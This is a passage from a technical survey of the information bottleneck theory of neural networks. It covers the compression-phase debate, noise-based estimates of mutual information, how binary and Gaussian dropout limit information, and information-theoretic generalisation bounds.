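Compression also did not need random updates, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as its cause. Tanh networks compressed about as much when every update used the whole data set, which removed the randomness. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. Random updates might spread the weights widely across repeated training runs, but that spread does not determine how uncertain the input is, given the activations of one trained network.

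One of their experiments supports the information view more. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The total information about the input, I(X;Z), rose during training, but the information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. A network can therefore discard information about irrelevant inputs without any fall in I(X;Z).

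### The reply from Tishby's side

*Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (Lorenzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered their critics by saying they had estimated the information incorrectly. This reply is partly convincing because the estimates depend heavily on the choice of bins, but it applies equally to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original experiment.

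*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) partly supports the original claim. The study used estimators that adapt to the activations and found compression even with activation functions that do not saturate (flatten out). However, the amount of compression varied greatly between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

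Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by using quantised networks, whose activations can take only a limited number of values, so the information is finite and can be computed exactly. In tanh networks, only the last hidden layer compressed, and they observed no compression in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. The output layer compressed in both. Larger networks lost no information even at low precision, because their many units together still gave every input its own activation pattern. The exact results therefore mostly support the critics, although they confirm some compression in tanh networks.

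### Noise as a measuring device

Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network itself, unlike bins or noise that a researcher adds only when calculating I(X;Z). Each hidden layer computes its activations from the noisy activations of the layer before, then adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each unit. The output layer has no noise. Because the noise passes through the network during training, I(X;Z) is finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

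They first checked that small noise leaves the network much as it was. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and counted errors on 10,000 validation images, averaged over eight runs:

| Noise | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Additive, σ = 0.05 | 50 |
| Additive, σ = 0.1 | 51 |
| Additive, σ = 0.2 | 86 |
| Additive, σ = 0.5 | 2,200 |
| Dropout, δ = 0.2 | 39 |

The activations with small noise were also similar to those without it, so the noisy network is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one. The table also shows a problem for the clustering view of dropout. Additive noise small enough to use for measurement did not reduce errors, while dropout reduced them by about a fifth. If noise only made clustering visible, dropout should not have helped either.

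To estimate I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), Goldfeld and colleagues use the fact that they know the noise exactly. They proceed as follows:

1. They run every input through the network and record the layer's activations just before its own noise.
2. They place a normal distribution with variance σ² around each recorded point. The average of these distributions approximates that of Z, and random sampling gives its entropy.
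3. They run a single input x through the network many times. The noise in earlier layers moves the recorded point each time, and the same procedure gives the entropy of Z for that input.
4. They average the result of step 3 over all inputs and subtract it from the result of step 2.

The estimate provably approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. Even for the small network with 12 inputs, the theorem requires four billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats. The experiments used four million, after checks showed that using more made no difference.

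### What happens when information falls

Goldfeld and colleagues started with one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other, and the noise has σ = 0.01. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same noisy activation and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the four noise clouds separate, and four fully separate clouds would carry 2 bits. As it grows further, the three inputs of the first class are pushed against the lower limit of the tanh, where their clouds merge one after another and the information dips each time. If the three merge completely, the information ends at 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

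With much larger noise, the same training produces no compression. The three clouds of the first class overlap from the start, so their merging does not affect the information. The information only rises, because the two classes move apart. Whether clustering appears as compression therefore depends on the noise level.

The small network with 12 inputs behaved the same way. With tanh units and σ = 0.005, the information in its fifth layer grew until about the 28th pass through the data, while the clouds were spreading out. Around the 80th pass the clouds began to cluster, and the information fell. With larger noise, they again clustered without much compression. ReLU networks barely compressed, because some activations gathered at zero while others kept moving outward along the positive axis, and the two effects cancelled.

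Compression does not require saturation. A linear version of the network also compressed as its inputs formed several clusters, and so did a tiny leaky ReLU network whose starting weights Goldfeld and colleagues chose to show the effect. These results correct Saxe and colleagues' explanation that compression comes from activation functions with two flat ends, since networks can also form clusters without such functions.

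Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the tanh network with a penalty that kept the rows of its weight matrices roughly perpendicular and of length 1. The units mostly stayed out of the flat regions, tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared. The penalised network reached 98% accuracy on test data, against 97% for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test loss also rose late in training, while the penalised network's did not. Compression was therefore not necessary for good results here, but the comparison does not show that it does harm, because the penalty may have helped for other reasons.

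In all of these small networks, the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the information. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had been measuring clustering, since activations that gather in a few places fill fewer bins. In a larger convolutional network, the binned entropy no longer measured even clustering, because nearly all 10,000 images still produced distinct patterns with only two bins per unit. The distances between activations did show clustering. After one pass through the data, distances within a class were already separated from distances between classes in the two fully connected layers.

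Tishby's co-author Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in his thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, credits this work with clarifying the geometric effects of compression. He therefore treats clustering as an explanation of compression rather than a refutation of it. The two sides disagree less about what happens in the layers than about whether it is useful to describe this in terms of information.

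### Estimating information in larger networks

Goldfeld and colleagues' method is limited to narrow layers because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the layer's width. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, keep the noisy network but shrink the data with an autoencoder before applying a standard mutual information estimator. Reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so no information is lost if the images vary in only a few independent ways and the autoencoder captures all of them. Butakov and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true mutual information.

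The method can also fail completely. Butakov and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, there are data from which the best linear autoencoder removes all of it. An autoencoder keeps the features whose loss would most increase the reconstruction error. If an image has a bright random background and one faint pixel that determines the label, the autoencoder may keep the background and drop the pixel.

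In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, they found several alternating periods of fitting and compression instead of one of each. These periods seemed to correspond to changes in how quickly the loss was falling. This supports the claim that information in a layer can fall during training, but not that training has two phases.

### A bound on information from the tightness of clusters

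Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turned the link between clustering and information into a theorem. Let g(X) be the noise-free activations of the last hidden layer, and let B be the length of the longest activation vector that any input can produce. The noisy representation is

Z = g(X) + B · E,

where E has independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance σ². Because the noise is proportional to B, the network cannot escape it by enlarging all of its activations. Divide the activations by B and let V be the average squared distance from an activation to the mean of its class. This is the within-class variance, and the theorem states that

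I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V/(2σ²) nats.

The same argument underlies Fischer and Alemi's penalty, but here the centre is the class mean and the noise has variance σ² instead of 1.

With V = 0.02 and σ² = 0.01, the bound is 0.02/0.02 = 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. If training halves the within-class variance, the bound falls to 0.5 nats. But reducing σ² to 0.001 raises it to 10 nats for the same clusters. The researcher chooses σ², and an ordinary network has no such noise, so only the change in the bound during training is informative about the network.

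The theorem guarantees little superfluous information when clusters are tight, but there can also be little when they are loose. Suppose each class consists of two equally common, very tight groups, each 0.1 from the class mean. Then V = 0.01, and with σ² = 0.0001 the bound is 50 nats. The actual superfluous information is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats, because all the layer reveals beyond the class is which of the two groups the input belongs to.

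### Why clustering can come long after fitting

Sakamoto and Sato also studied how long the clusters take to form, which depends on weight decay, the usual name for a ridge penalty on a network's weights. With learning rate η and weight decay strength λ, they prove that the training loss is small after on the order of 1/η steps, and the within-class variance on the training data is small after on the order of 1/(λη) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, these are 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

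Roughly, the loss changes the weights a lot until the network fits the training examples, and only a little after that. Weight decay still shrinks the weights by a fraction λη at every step, which slowly removes variation that isn't needed for the fit. This takes longer when λ is smaller.

The proof assumes squared loss, smooth activation functions, layers that narrow towards the output and a special initialisation. It guarantees that the clusters are tight by the later time, but not that they stay loose until then. A separate theorem bounds the difference between the within-class variance on new data and on the training data. This bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per class.

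Evidence for the delay itself comes from experiments in which Sakamoto and Sato trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on handwritten digits. They made the initial weights eight times larger than usual, which is known to produce grokking, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted the training data. Test accuracy rose as the clusters tightened, rather than when the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set. With stronger weight decay, both changes happened earlier. In one run with λ = 0.01, test accuracy was 88% after 100,000 steps, which is poor for this task, so these networks are not typical of good practice.

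The superfluous information also fell earlier with stronger weight decay, although at the strongest settings the fall came slightly later than the clustering. Sakamoto and Sato reduced the data to four dimensions, then measured this information with the method of Butakov and colleagues. Some estimates were negative, which the true value cannot be, so only their trend is informative. A different measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

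Sakamoto and Sato used ReLU networks, in which earlier researchers had found little or no compression. Their results may differ because they scaled the noise with the activations, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues kept its size fixed while the ReLU activations grew. Sakamoto and Sato also trained for a long time with weight decay, which Chelombiev and colleagues had already found to increase compression.

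### Redefining complexity

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, responded to the sceptics by replacing I(X;Z) with a complexity measure based on how much single input features reveal about the network's correct predictions. For each feature, they add the information from that feature alone to the information from all the other features together. The complexity is half the average of these sums. It is low when the prediction depends on combining features, a property they call synergy.

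For example, imagine two networks whose input is two fair coin flips. One always correctly predicts whether the flips differ, and the other always correctly predicts the first flip. The ordinary I(X;Z) of the output is 1 bit for both. Under the new measure, the first network has a complexity of 0, because neither flip alone gives any information about whether they differ, and the second has a complexity of half a bit.

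Westphal and colleagues tested five activation functions on the small network with 12 inputs. The ordinary measure showed compression only with tanh, while their measure showed it with all five, including ReLU. Their measure also fell during training in image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers, where the ordinary measure hardly changed. They still estimated information mainly by binning, though they report similar results with another method. For the image classifiers, they first reduced each image's 3,072 pixel values to 50 components.

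The quantity that falls in these results is different from the one in the ordinary theory, so they do not show that the theory was right about ReLU networks. Westphal and colleagues prove that, with perfect training accuracy, the new objective is at least as high as the old one. But both objectives are meant to be maximised, and a high value of the new one does not guarantee a high value of the old one. At perfect accuracy, the predictions also match the labels, and the new complexity depends only on the data. Two networks that classify every training example correctly would then have the same complexity, even if one had tight clusters in its hidden layers and the other had none.

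## How much information a noisy layer carries

The effect of noise on I(X;Z) depends heavily on its type. Binary dropout can leave a layer with almost all its information, or even an infinite amount, while Gaussian dropout with the same variance can limit a unit to less than one bit.

### Dropping a unit as an erasure

In information theory, an erasure channel either delivers a value intact or reports that the value is lost. Binary dropout works this way if a unit's activation takes discrete values and is never zero. A zero after dropout then always means that dropout removed the unit. Write A for the activation without noise. The next layer receives A exactly with probability 1−δ and learns nothing about it otherwise, so

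I(X;Z) = (1−δ) H(A).

This is why the hidden unit in the cats and dogs example, which holds 2 bits, keeps 1 bit on average at δ = 0.5. On any single training step, it keeps either both bits or neither.

The entropy of the unit's output can stay the same despite this loss. *Rethinking the Usage of Batch Normalization and Dropout* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the entropy after dropout is (1−δ)H(A) plus the entropy of the mask. For the 2-bit unit at δ = 0.5, that is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as before dropout. But the second bit only records whether dropout removed the unit, which gives no information about the input.

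The loss is greater if zero is also one of the unit's ordinary values, as it is for a ReLU. Tetelman (2020), in *On Compression Principle and Bayesian Optimization for Neural Networks*, treats each ReLU unit as a bit that is on or off. If the two states are equally likely, the unit keeps only 0.311 bits at δ = 0.5 instead of 0.5, because a zero could mean either that the unit was off or that dropout removed it. A unit that is on 40% of the time keeps 0.322 bits, the most that one on-off unit can carry at this dropout probability.

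### Redundancy protects information from dropout

Suppose ten units all hold the same bit, as either −1 or 1, so that any surviving unit reveals it. At δ = 0.5, dropout removes all ten with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the layer keeps 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.999 bits. If the ten units held ten independent bits instead, the layer would keep 5 of the 10. A layer can therefore protect its information from dropout by holding fewer distinct bits and repeating each one across several units.

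The fraction 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ is also the contraction coefficient of this layer. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar argument to show that the trained weights contain less information about a training example as the dropout probability on the input rises.

Chen and colleagues also proved that dropout cuts the mutual information between two units to (1−δ)² of its previous value. At a dropout rate of δ = 0.5, two units that each copy the same bit go from sharing 1 bit to sharing 0.25 bits. Together they still carry 0.75 bits about the input, so redundancy can preserve most of the information even when the units look nearly independent.

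The simplest error-correcting code copies each bit to several units. Better codes spread many bits over many units, so that all the bits can usually be recovered from the units that were not dropped. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) proved that m independent units that could each carry C bits without noise can together carry at most (1−δ)mC bits when each is dropped with probability δ, and that they can nearly reach this limit if C is large.

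Such codes matter most in networks with several dropout layers. Without redundancy, each layer loses a fraction δ of the information that reaches it. With δ = 0.5 and five dropout layers, about 3% remains. With a good code, each layer can restore what dropout removed and then pass the information on, so nearly half of the original capacity can remain after all five layers.

Marshall and Kirchner found signs that networks learn to do this. They trained a very deep network with dropout only to preserve its input, and the estimated information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. In image autoencoders, higher dropout probabilities made the activations vary along fewer directions, which suggests more redundancy. They did not identify the code the networks had learned.

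These results are a problem for the information view of binary dropout. A layer of 100 units that stores each activation as a 32-bit number has a capacity of about 3,200 bits. Dropout with δ = 0.5 lowers this to about 1,600 bits, which is still about a hundred times the 15.9 bits needed to identify one of 60,000 training images. The layer may not need a special code to preserve this information. If every image gives every unit a distinct, nonzero activation, any one surviving unit identifies the image. The layer then loses information only when dropout removes all 100 units, which happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Binary dropout hardly reduces the amount of information, though it may make it harder for the next layer to use.

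### Binary dropout with a continuous input

With a continuous input, a noise-free layer already carries infinite information for most activation functions. In 2023, Adilova and colleagues proved that binary dropout does not change this. Let B be the dropout mask for N units. The proof starts from the inequality

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Z|B) − H(B).

The first term on the right is the information Z carries for someone who also knows the mask. Not knowing the mask can reduce this information by at most H(B), which is no more than N bits because the mask is a string of N zeros and ones.

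The first term is an average over all possible masks. One mask keeps every unit, and it has a small but positive probability, (1−δ)ᴺ. With this mask, Z is the noise-free representation, which carries infinite information. The average is therefore infinite, and subtracting N bits leaves it infinite.

For 100 units at δ = 0.5, the mask that keeps every unit has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it would practically never occur in training. However, a second theorem shows that the result does not depend on this mask and holds for any way of choosing masks, including a rule that always drops exactly half of the units. Each mask leaves a smaller network, and Amjad and Geiger's theorem about infinite information applies to that network too. The information is therefore infinite unless every mask that can occur cuts the layer off from the input, in which case it is zero. Adilova and colleagues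 conclude that any finite estimate for a network with binary dropout is "infinitely wrong".

Both theorems have the same exceptions as Amjad and Geiger's. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues prove in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that a plain ReLU network can carry finite information for infinitely many continuous input distributions. They also point out that information is always finite on a digital computer, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In practice, "infinite" means that binary dropout itself sets no limit, and that any limit comes from the number format or the size of the data set.

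### Why continuous multiplicative noise makes the information finite

Binary dropout passes on the surviving activations exactly, apart from a known scale factor. Gaussian dropout randomly perturbs every nonzero activation, which makes the information the layer carries finite under conditions that Adilova and colleagues give in another theorem.

Their proof uses the entropy of continuous quantities, called differential entropy and written h. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and it falls towards minus infinity as a distribution narrows to a point. If the activations are never exactly zero,

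I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X),

so the information is finite if h(Z) has an upper limit and h(Z|X) has a lower one.

The upper limit comes from the variance of Z. The theorem assumes bounded inputs and activation functions of limited steepness, so the activations are bounded too. If the noise D also has a bounded mean square, as the theorem assumes, then the variance of Z = f(X) · D is bounded. This limits the differential entropy of Z, because the normal distribution has the highest differential entropy for a given variance.

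For the lower limit, fix an input x. The representation of a single unit is then the noise multiplied by the constant f(x). Multiplying a random number by a constant adds the logarithm of the constant's size to its differential entropy:

h(Z|X = x) = h(D) + log |f(x)|.

The average over inputs is finite if h(D) is finite and the average of log |f(X)| is not minus infinity. For a whole layer, the noise must be independent across units given the input, so that the units' conditional entropies add up.

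The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the proof treats activations that are exactly zero separately. The pattern of zeros in a layer of N units carries at most N bits, and the zero values add no further information.

For example, suppose a unit's activation f(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and Gaussian dropout has σ² = 1, which matches the variance of binary dropout with δ = 0.5. The average of ln f(X) is −1, so h(Z|X) is ½ ln(2πe) − 1 nats. The variance of Z is 5/12, so h(Z) is at most ½ ln(2πe × 5/12) nats. The unit therefore carries at most 0.56 nats, or 0.81 bits, of information about X. With binary dropout of the same mean and variance, it carries infinite information.

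### Activations close to zero

This proof requires the condition on log |f(X)| because multiplicative noise becomes weak near zero. At σ = 1, the noise on an activation of 0.001 has a standard deviation of 0.001. If many inputs produced activations ever closer to zero, the average of log |f(X)| could be minus infinity.

Adilova and colleagues constructed an example, which they describe as unrealistic, where the theorem does not apply. A single ReLU unit copies an input that lies between e⁻³ and e⁻² half of the time, between e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁴ a quarter of the time, between e⁻⁹ and e⁻⁸ an eighth of the time, and so on. The average logarithm of its activation is minus infinity. The information is still finite, because the interval carries only 2 bits and the noise blurs the differences within an interval, where activations vary by at most a factor of e. A finite average logarithm is therefore sufficient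 but not necessary for finite information.

The condition holds for ReLU networks if the input has a bounded range and a bounded density, meaning that the probability of any region of inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its volume. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. An activation that approaches zero on a sloping piece does so at a constant rate, so values very close to zero are rare enough for the average logarithm to stay finite.

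In 2026, Adilova and colleagues extended this result to networks with analytic activation functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. These include tanh, the logistic function and the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The layer's activations are then analytic functions of the input. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set with probability zero, such as a curve in a plane.

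The average logarithm of an activation's size could still be minus infinity if the activation were extremely flat near its zeros. The Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out. At a small distance r from the nearest zero, the size of the activation is at least C · r^q for some positive constants C and q. Its logarithm is therefore at least log C + q log r, which goes to minus infinity slowly enough that its average is finite. For example, if the activation is x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the average natural logarithm is −2.

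The two results cover most common activation functions, but neither strictly applies to a network that mixes ReLU units with smooth ones. Both also assume that the input has a density over the whole space of pixel values. If photographs vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels, they lie on a lower-dimensional surface in that space and have no such density. When the network learns the noise level, as in Information Dropout, the theorem requires a lower limit on the noise, because the layer would become deterministic again if the noise shrank to zero.

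### Escaping additive noise by enlarging the activations

Training can enlarge the activations and so raise the limit set by additive noise. For the earlier unit with a noise variance of 0.25, activations ten times larger raise the limit from 1.16 bits to ½ log₂(1 + 100/0.25) = 4.3 bits. Each further tenfold increase adds about 3.3 bits.

Shekhovtsov and Flach point out in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018) that a ReLU network can suppress the noise completely by scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down another's, without changing its noise-free output. A penalty on large weights discourages this. If two layers have equal sums of squared weights, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the other's by 10 makes the combined sum about 50 times larger.

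Larger weights cannot raise the limit indefinitely when the activation function is bounded. A tanh unit's activation stays between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. With noise of variance 0.25 added after the tanh, the unit can carry at most 1.16 bits, however large the weights grow. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, found a similar contrast in networks with random weights and a fixed amount of additive noise. As they scaled up the weights, the information kept rising with linear and ReLU units but fell with units that saturate.

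A more direct remedy ties the noise to the size of the activations. Shekhovtsov and Flach recommend adding noise after a normalisation step, which holds each unit's mean and variance fixed. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, measure how far a unit's values spread around their mean in the current batch and add normal noise in proportion. If the activations become ten times larger, so does the noise. They also prevent backpropagation from adjusting the spread to reduce the noise.

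Eftekhari and Papyan use noise without aiming to limit information. Before adding it, they transform each unit's values to bring them closer to a normal distribution, which, for a given variance, carries the most information through normally distributed noise. With this method, an image transformer's accuracy on photographs from 1,000 classes rose from 71.5% to 75.3%. The comparison changes both the noise and the shape of the distribution, so it does not isolate the effect of information. But it shows that a method that adds noise can improve accuracy even when it encourages units to carry more information.

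### Why rescaling does not work against multiplicative noise

As Camuto and colleagues note, multiplying an activation f by a random number G is the same as adding noise that scales with the activation:

f · G = f + f · (G − 1).

Making f ten times larger therefore adds log 10 to both h(Z) and h(Z|X), so their difference stays the same. The unit with a uniform activation still carries at most 0.81 bits if its range is 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1.

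A network can still reduce the effect of multiplicative noise in other ways, such as shifting the activations. Suppose a unit has an activation of either 100 or 101, and σ = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so the two values are almost indistinguishable. Lowering the unit's bias by 99 changes the activations to 1 and 2, with noise of only 0.1 and 0.2, so the unit carries almost a full bit. The next layer can compensate for the shift through its own biases.

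A layer can also use exact zeros to carry information through Gaussian dropout, because zero times any number is zero. If 100 ReLU units are each on for half of the inputs, independently, their pattern of on and off units carries 100 bits through Gaussian dropout at any noise level. Binary dropout at δ = 0.5 would keep only 31 of those bits, because a zero could mean either that the unit was off or that it was dropped. However, binary dropout preserves the size of the activations that survive, which Gaussian dropout blurs.

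### Estimating information under Gaussian dropout

Finite information can in principle be measured. In a 2023 paper, Adilova and colleagues adapted the method that Goldfeld and colleagues had used for additive noise. Both methods estimate h(Z) by placing a normal distribution around each recorded activation vector, but in the adapted method the standard deviation in each unit is σ times the size of that unit's activation.

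The measurement covers only the first layer with dropout, where the distribution of Z for a given input is known exactly, so h(Z|X) can be calculated without sampling the noise. It is the sum, over all units, of each unit's average of log(σ|f(x)|√(2πe)) over the inputs. This formula does not work when f(x) is exactly zero, a case that is treated separately in the theory.

Adilova and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with normally distributed inputs. Its estimates were slightly higher than those of an established method, as expected, because the established method tends to underestimate. Binning underestimated the information with wide bins and overestimated it with narrow ones. With many dimensions, almost every sample fell into its own combination of bins, so the binned estimate quickly reached its maximum, the logarithm of the number of samples.

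The new method can also be inaccurate in large layers. To save computation, it places noise clouds around only a limited number of inputs. If a noisy sample comes from any other input, the approximate distribution may give it a density that is far too low. On average, this makes the estimates of h(Z), and therefore of the information, too high. Adilova and colleagues (2026), who use a different estimator, warn that estimates for complex, high-dimensional representations can depend heavily on the method.

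### Compression in trained dropout networks

The 2023 experiments began with three networks:

| Network | Data | Layer with noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | Second-to-last | 99 |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 512, 128 and 32 units | Handwritten digits | Second-to-last | 97 |
| ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network | Small photographs, 10 classes | Extra layer of 128 units before the output | 94 |

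All three used Gaussian dropout, and Adilova and colleagues also trained LeNet with Information Dropout. They needed no separate estimator for Information Dropout because the penalty in the training loss already gives an upper bound on the information.

In every case, their estimates of I(X;Z) fell substantially during training, but the binning estimates did not. This was true on both training and test data and, in the fully connected network, also for noise variances of 0.2 and 0.4. Changing the number of bins did not reveal any compression. With enough bins, every sample had its own combination of bins, so the whole information plane shrank to a single point.

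Another experiment used a seven-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, with Information Dropout after the third layer. Increasing the information penalty β lowered I(X;Z), as intended. At β = 20, the test error was 5 percentage points higher and the training error 10 points higher, so the limit on information had become harmful.

The fall in information during training was larger with a small β and almost absent with a large one. In a network with a quarter as many filters, information rose throughout training even with a small β. Adilova and colleagues suggest that β determines how much information a layer has at the end of training, while the size of the network determines how that amount changes along the way. If so, a compression phase is not a general feature of successful training, even when the loss penalises information directly.

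The size of the estimates is also hard to reconcile with the information view. I(X;Z) was often orders of magnitude larger than I(Z;Y), which cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.3 nats with ten classes. If I(X;Z) is 100 times this limit, or 230 nats, at least 99% of that information is irrelevant to the class. Adilova and colleagues write that, if their estimates are reasonably accurate, a connection between compression and generalisation is "questionable". They regard the experiments as preliminary and do not claim to have confirmed or refuted the information bottleneck theory.

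Adilova and colleagues are also unsure what kind of compression they measured. Goldfeld and colleagues had found that, with additive noise, information fell as the activations clustered. With multiplicative noise, information might have fallen without clustering, or there might have been too few samples for binning to detect the clustering. As in the earlier example, information can fall without clustering if two activations move from 1 and 2 to 100 and 101. They stay the same distance apart, but the noise becomes large enough to hide the difference. Adilova and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their networks.

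### Noise is usually off at test time

These limits apply only while the noise is on. Adilova and colleagues therefore left it on when they measured information on test data in both their 2023 and 2026 papers. They cite Srivastava and colleagues' view that averaging over random masks is the theoretically sound way to make predictions. Most users make a single noise-free pass instead, which makes the network deterministic again.

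Without noise, the unit that carried at most 0.81 bits during training carries infinite information about a continuous input. For a data set of 60,000 images, the layer carries the full 15.9 bits if every image produces different activations. Kawaguchi and colleagues account for this in their theory of generalisation, which describes the layer at test time and typically treats it as deterministic. A low I(X;Z) measured with dropout on therefore cannot simply be inserted into such a theory.

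Training with noise can still affect the final network through its weights. Later layers may become insensitive to small differences between activations because noise hid those differences during training, but this does not remove the differences from the earlier layer. Goldfeld and colleagues found that dropout, like small additive noise, left a network's internal representations similar to those of a network trained without noise.

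## Do limits on information prove that a network will generalise?

A low I(X;Z) does not by itself guarantee a small generalisation gap. A layer can carry very little information about its input while the weights that compute it contain a lot of information about the training examples. The guarantees researchers have proved therefore also limit the information in the weights. Guarantees that account for how noise reduces information give almost no benefit in layers of ordinary width.

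### Information about an input and information about the training set

I(X;Z) measures how much a trained network's activations Z reveal about a single input X, with the weights held fixed. For information in the weights, the channel is the training process, which takes a training set S of n examples as input and outputs the trained weights W. I(S;W) measures how much the weights reveal about which examples were in the training set. It is zero if the weights don't depend on the training set, and at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats if training can only produce 1,000 different weight settings.

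Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, call a low I(X;Z) a compressed input and a low I(S;W) a compressed model. They note that researchers have used the name "information bottleneck" for both.

Noise in the weights links the information in the weights to the information in the activations. Suppose a unit computes Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and each weight has independent noise with variance s². The sum then has noise with variance s² Σⱼ xⱼ². Noise that limits the information the weights can hold about the training set therefore also limits the information the activation can hold about the input. Achille and Soatto studied this kind of link in their 2018 work on invariance, which means that a representation stays the same when irrelevant features of the input change. Activations with little information about the input can still come from weights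 that hold a lot about the training set, so limiting the information in the activations does not necessarily limit the information in the weights.

### A guarantee based on the weights

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the average generalisation gap is at most

√(2σ² I(S;W)/n),

where information is in nats and σ describes how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, σ is at most ½ and the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

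The proof compares the average loss of the weights W on two data sets of the same size. On the training set S, which produced W, this average is the training error. On a fresh data set, it is the error on new data. The only difference is that W depends on S but not on the fresh data. Mutual information measures this dependence, and a general lemma limits how much the dependence can change an average. The n in the bound appears because the mean of n independent losses varies less than a single loss.

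With 60,000 training images and 600 nats of information about them in the weights, the average gap between training and test error is at most 7.1 percentage points. Above 120,000 nats, or 2 nats per image, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A network with a million 32-bit weights can store about 22 million nats, so its size alone does not give a useful bound. For the bound to be useful, training must leave nearly all of that capacity free of information about the particular examples.

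One way to limit I(S;W), the information the weights W carry about the training set S, is to add noise to the training procedure. Another is to penalise I(S;W) directly. Xu and Raginsky show that this penalty leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training loss rises.

Weights can also hold information that never affects the output, such as the relative scale of a ReLU network's layers. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) therefore aims for bounds based on the information in the predictions instead. It also extends Xu and Raginsky's result to random subsets of the training set.

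### The conjecture about activations

Supporters of the information bottleneck wanted a similar guarantee for I(X;Z). According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and coauthors conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1−q over the choice of training set, the gap is at most

√((2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/q))/(2n)),

with I(X;Z) in bits. The informal argument counts possible classifiers. A layer that carries I bits has about 2^I distinguishable values, and there are 2 to the power 2^I ways to give each value a yes-or-no label. In standard learning theory, the gap is at most about the square root of the logarithm of the number of classifiers, divided by n. Taking the logarithm removes one of the two exponentials.

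With 60,000 images and q = 0.05, the conjectured limit is 18 percentage points for a layer that carries 12 bits and 9 points for one that carries 10. In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv describes M bits of compression as equivalent to multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M.

The counting argument fails even if the representation is fixed before training, because a variable with low entropy can still have an enormous number of rare values. Following Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, suppose an input is 0 with a probability of 99% and otherwise takes one of about 2⁹² equally likely values. Its entropy is only 1 bit. If the rare values have arbitrary labels, a classifier can only guess the labels of those it has not seen, which gives an error of 0.5% that no realistic amount of data would noticeably reduce.

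For fixed representations and yes-or-no labels, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a corrected version. Apart from a small term for the probability of failure, the number of examples that guarantees a gap of at most ε is

2^(6H/ε)/ε²,

where H is the entropy of the representation. Lower entropy does reduce this number exponentially, as the conjecture's supporters had hoped. But ε is also in the exponent. For H = 2 bits and a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the formula requires more than 2¹²⁰ examples.

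### How a one-bit representation can memorise

The more serious problem is that networks learn their representations from the training data, which can lead to overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges this in his thesis, but argues that the random diffusion of the weights during training prevents it. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed with a counterexample that a limit on I(X;Z) does not prevent overfitting.

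Suppose a training set has 30,000 photographs of cats and 30,000 of dogs. An encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation, outputs the correct label for each of these photographs and "cat" for any other image. The representation is a single bit, so I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit, and the training error is zero. If half of all new photographs show dogs, the error on new data is 50%. The conjectured bound would limit the gap between the two errors to 0.7 percentage points.

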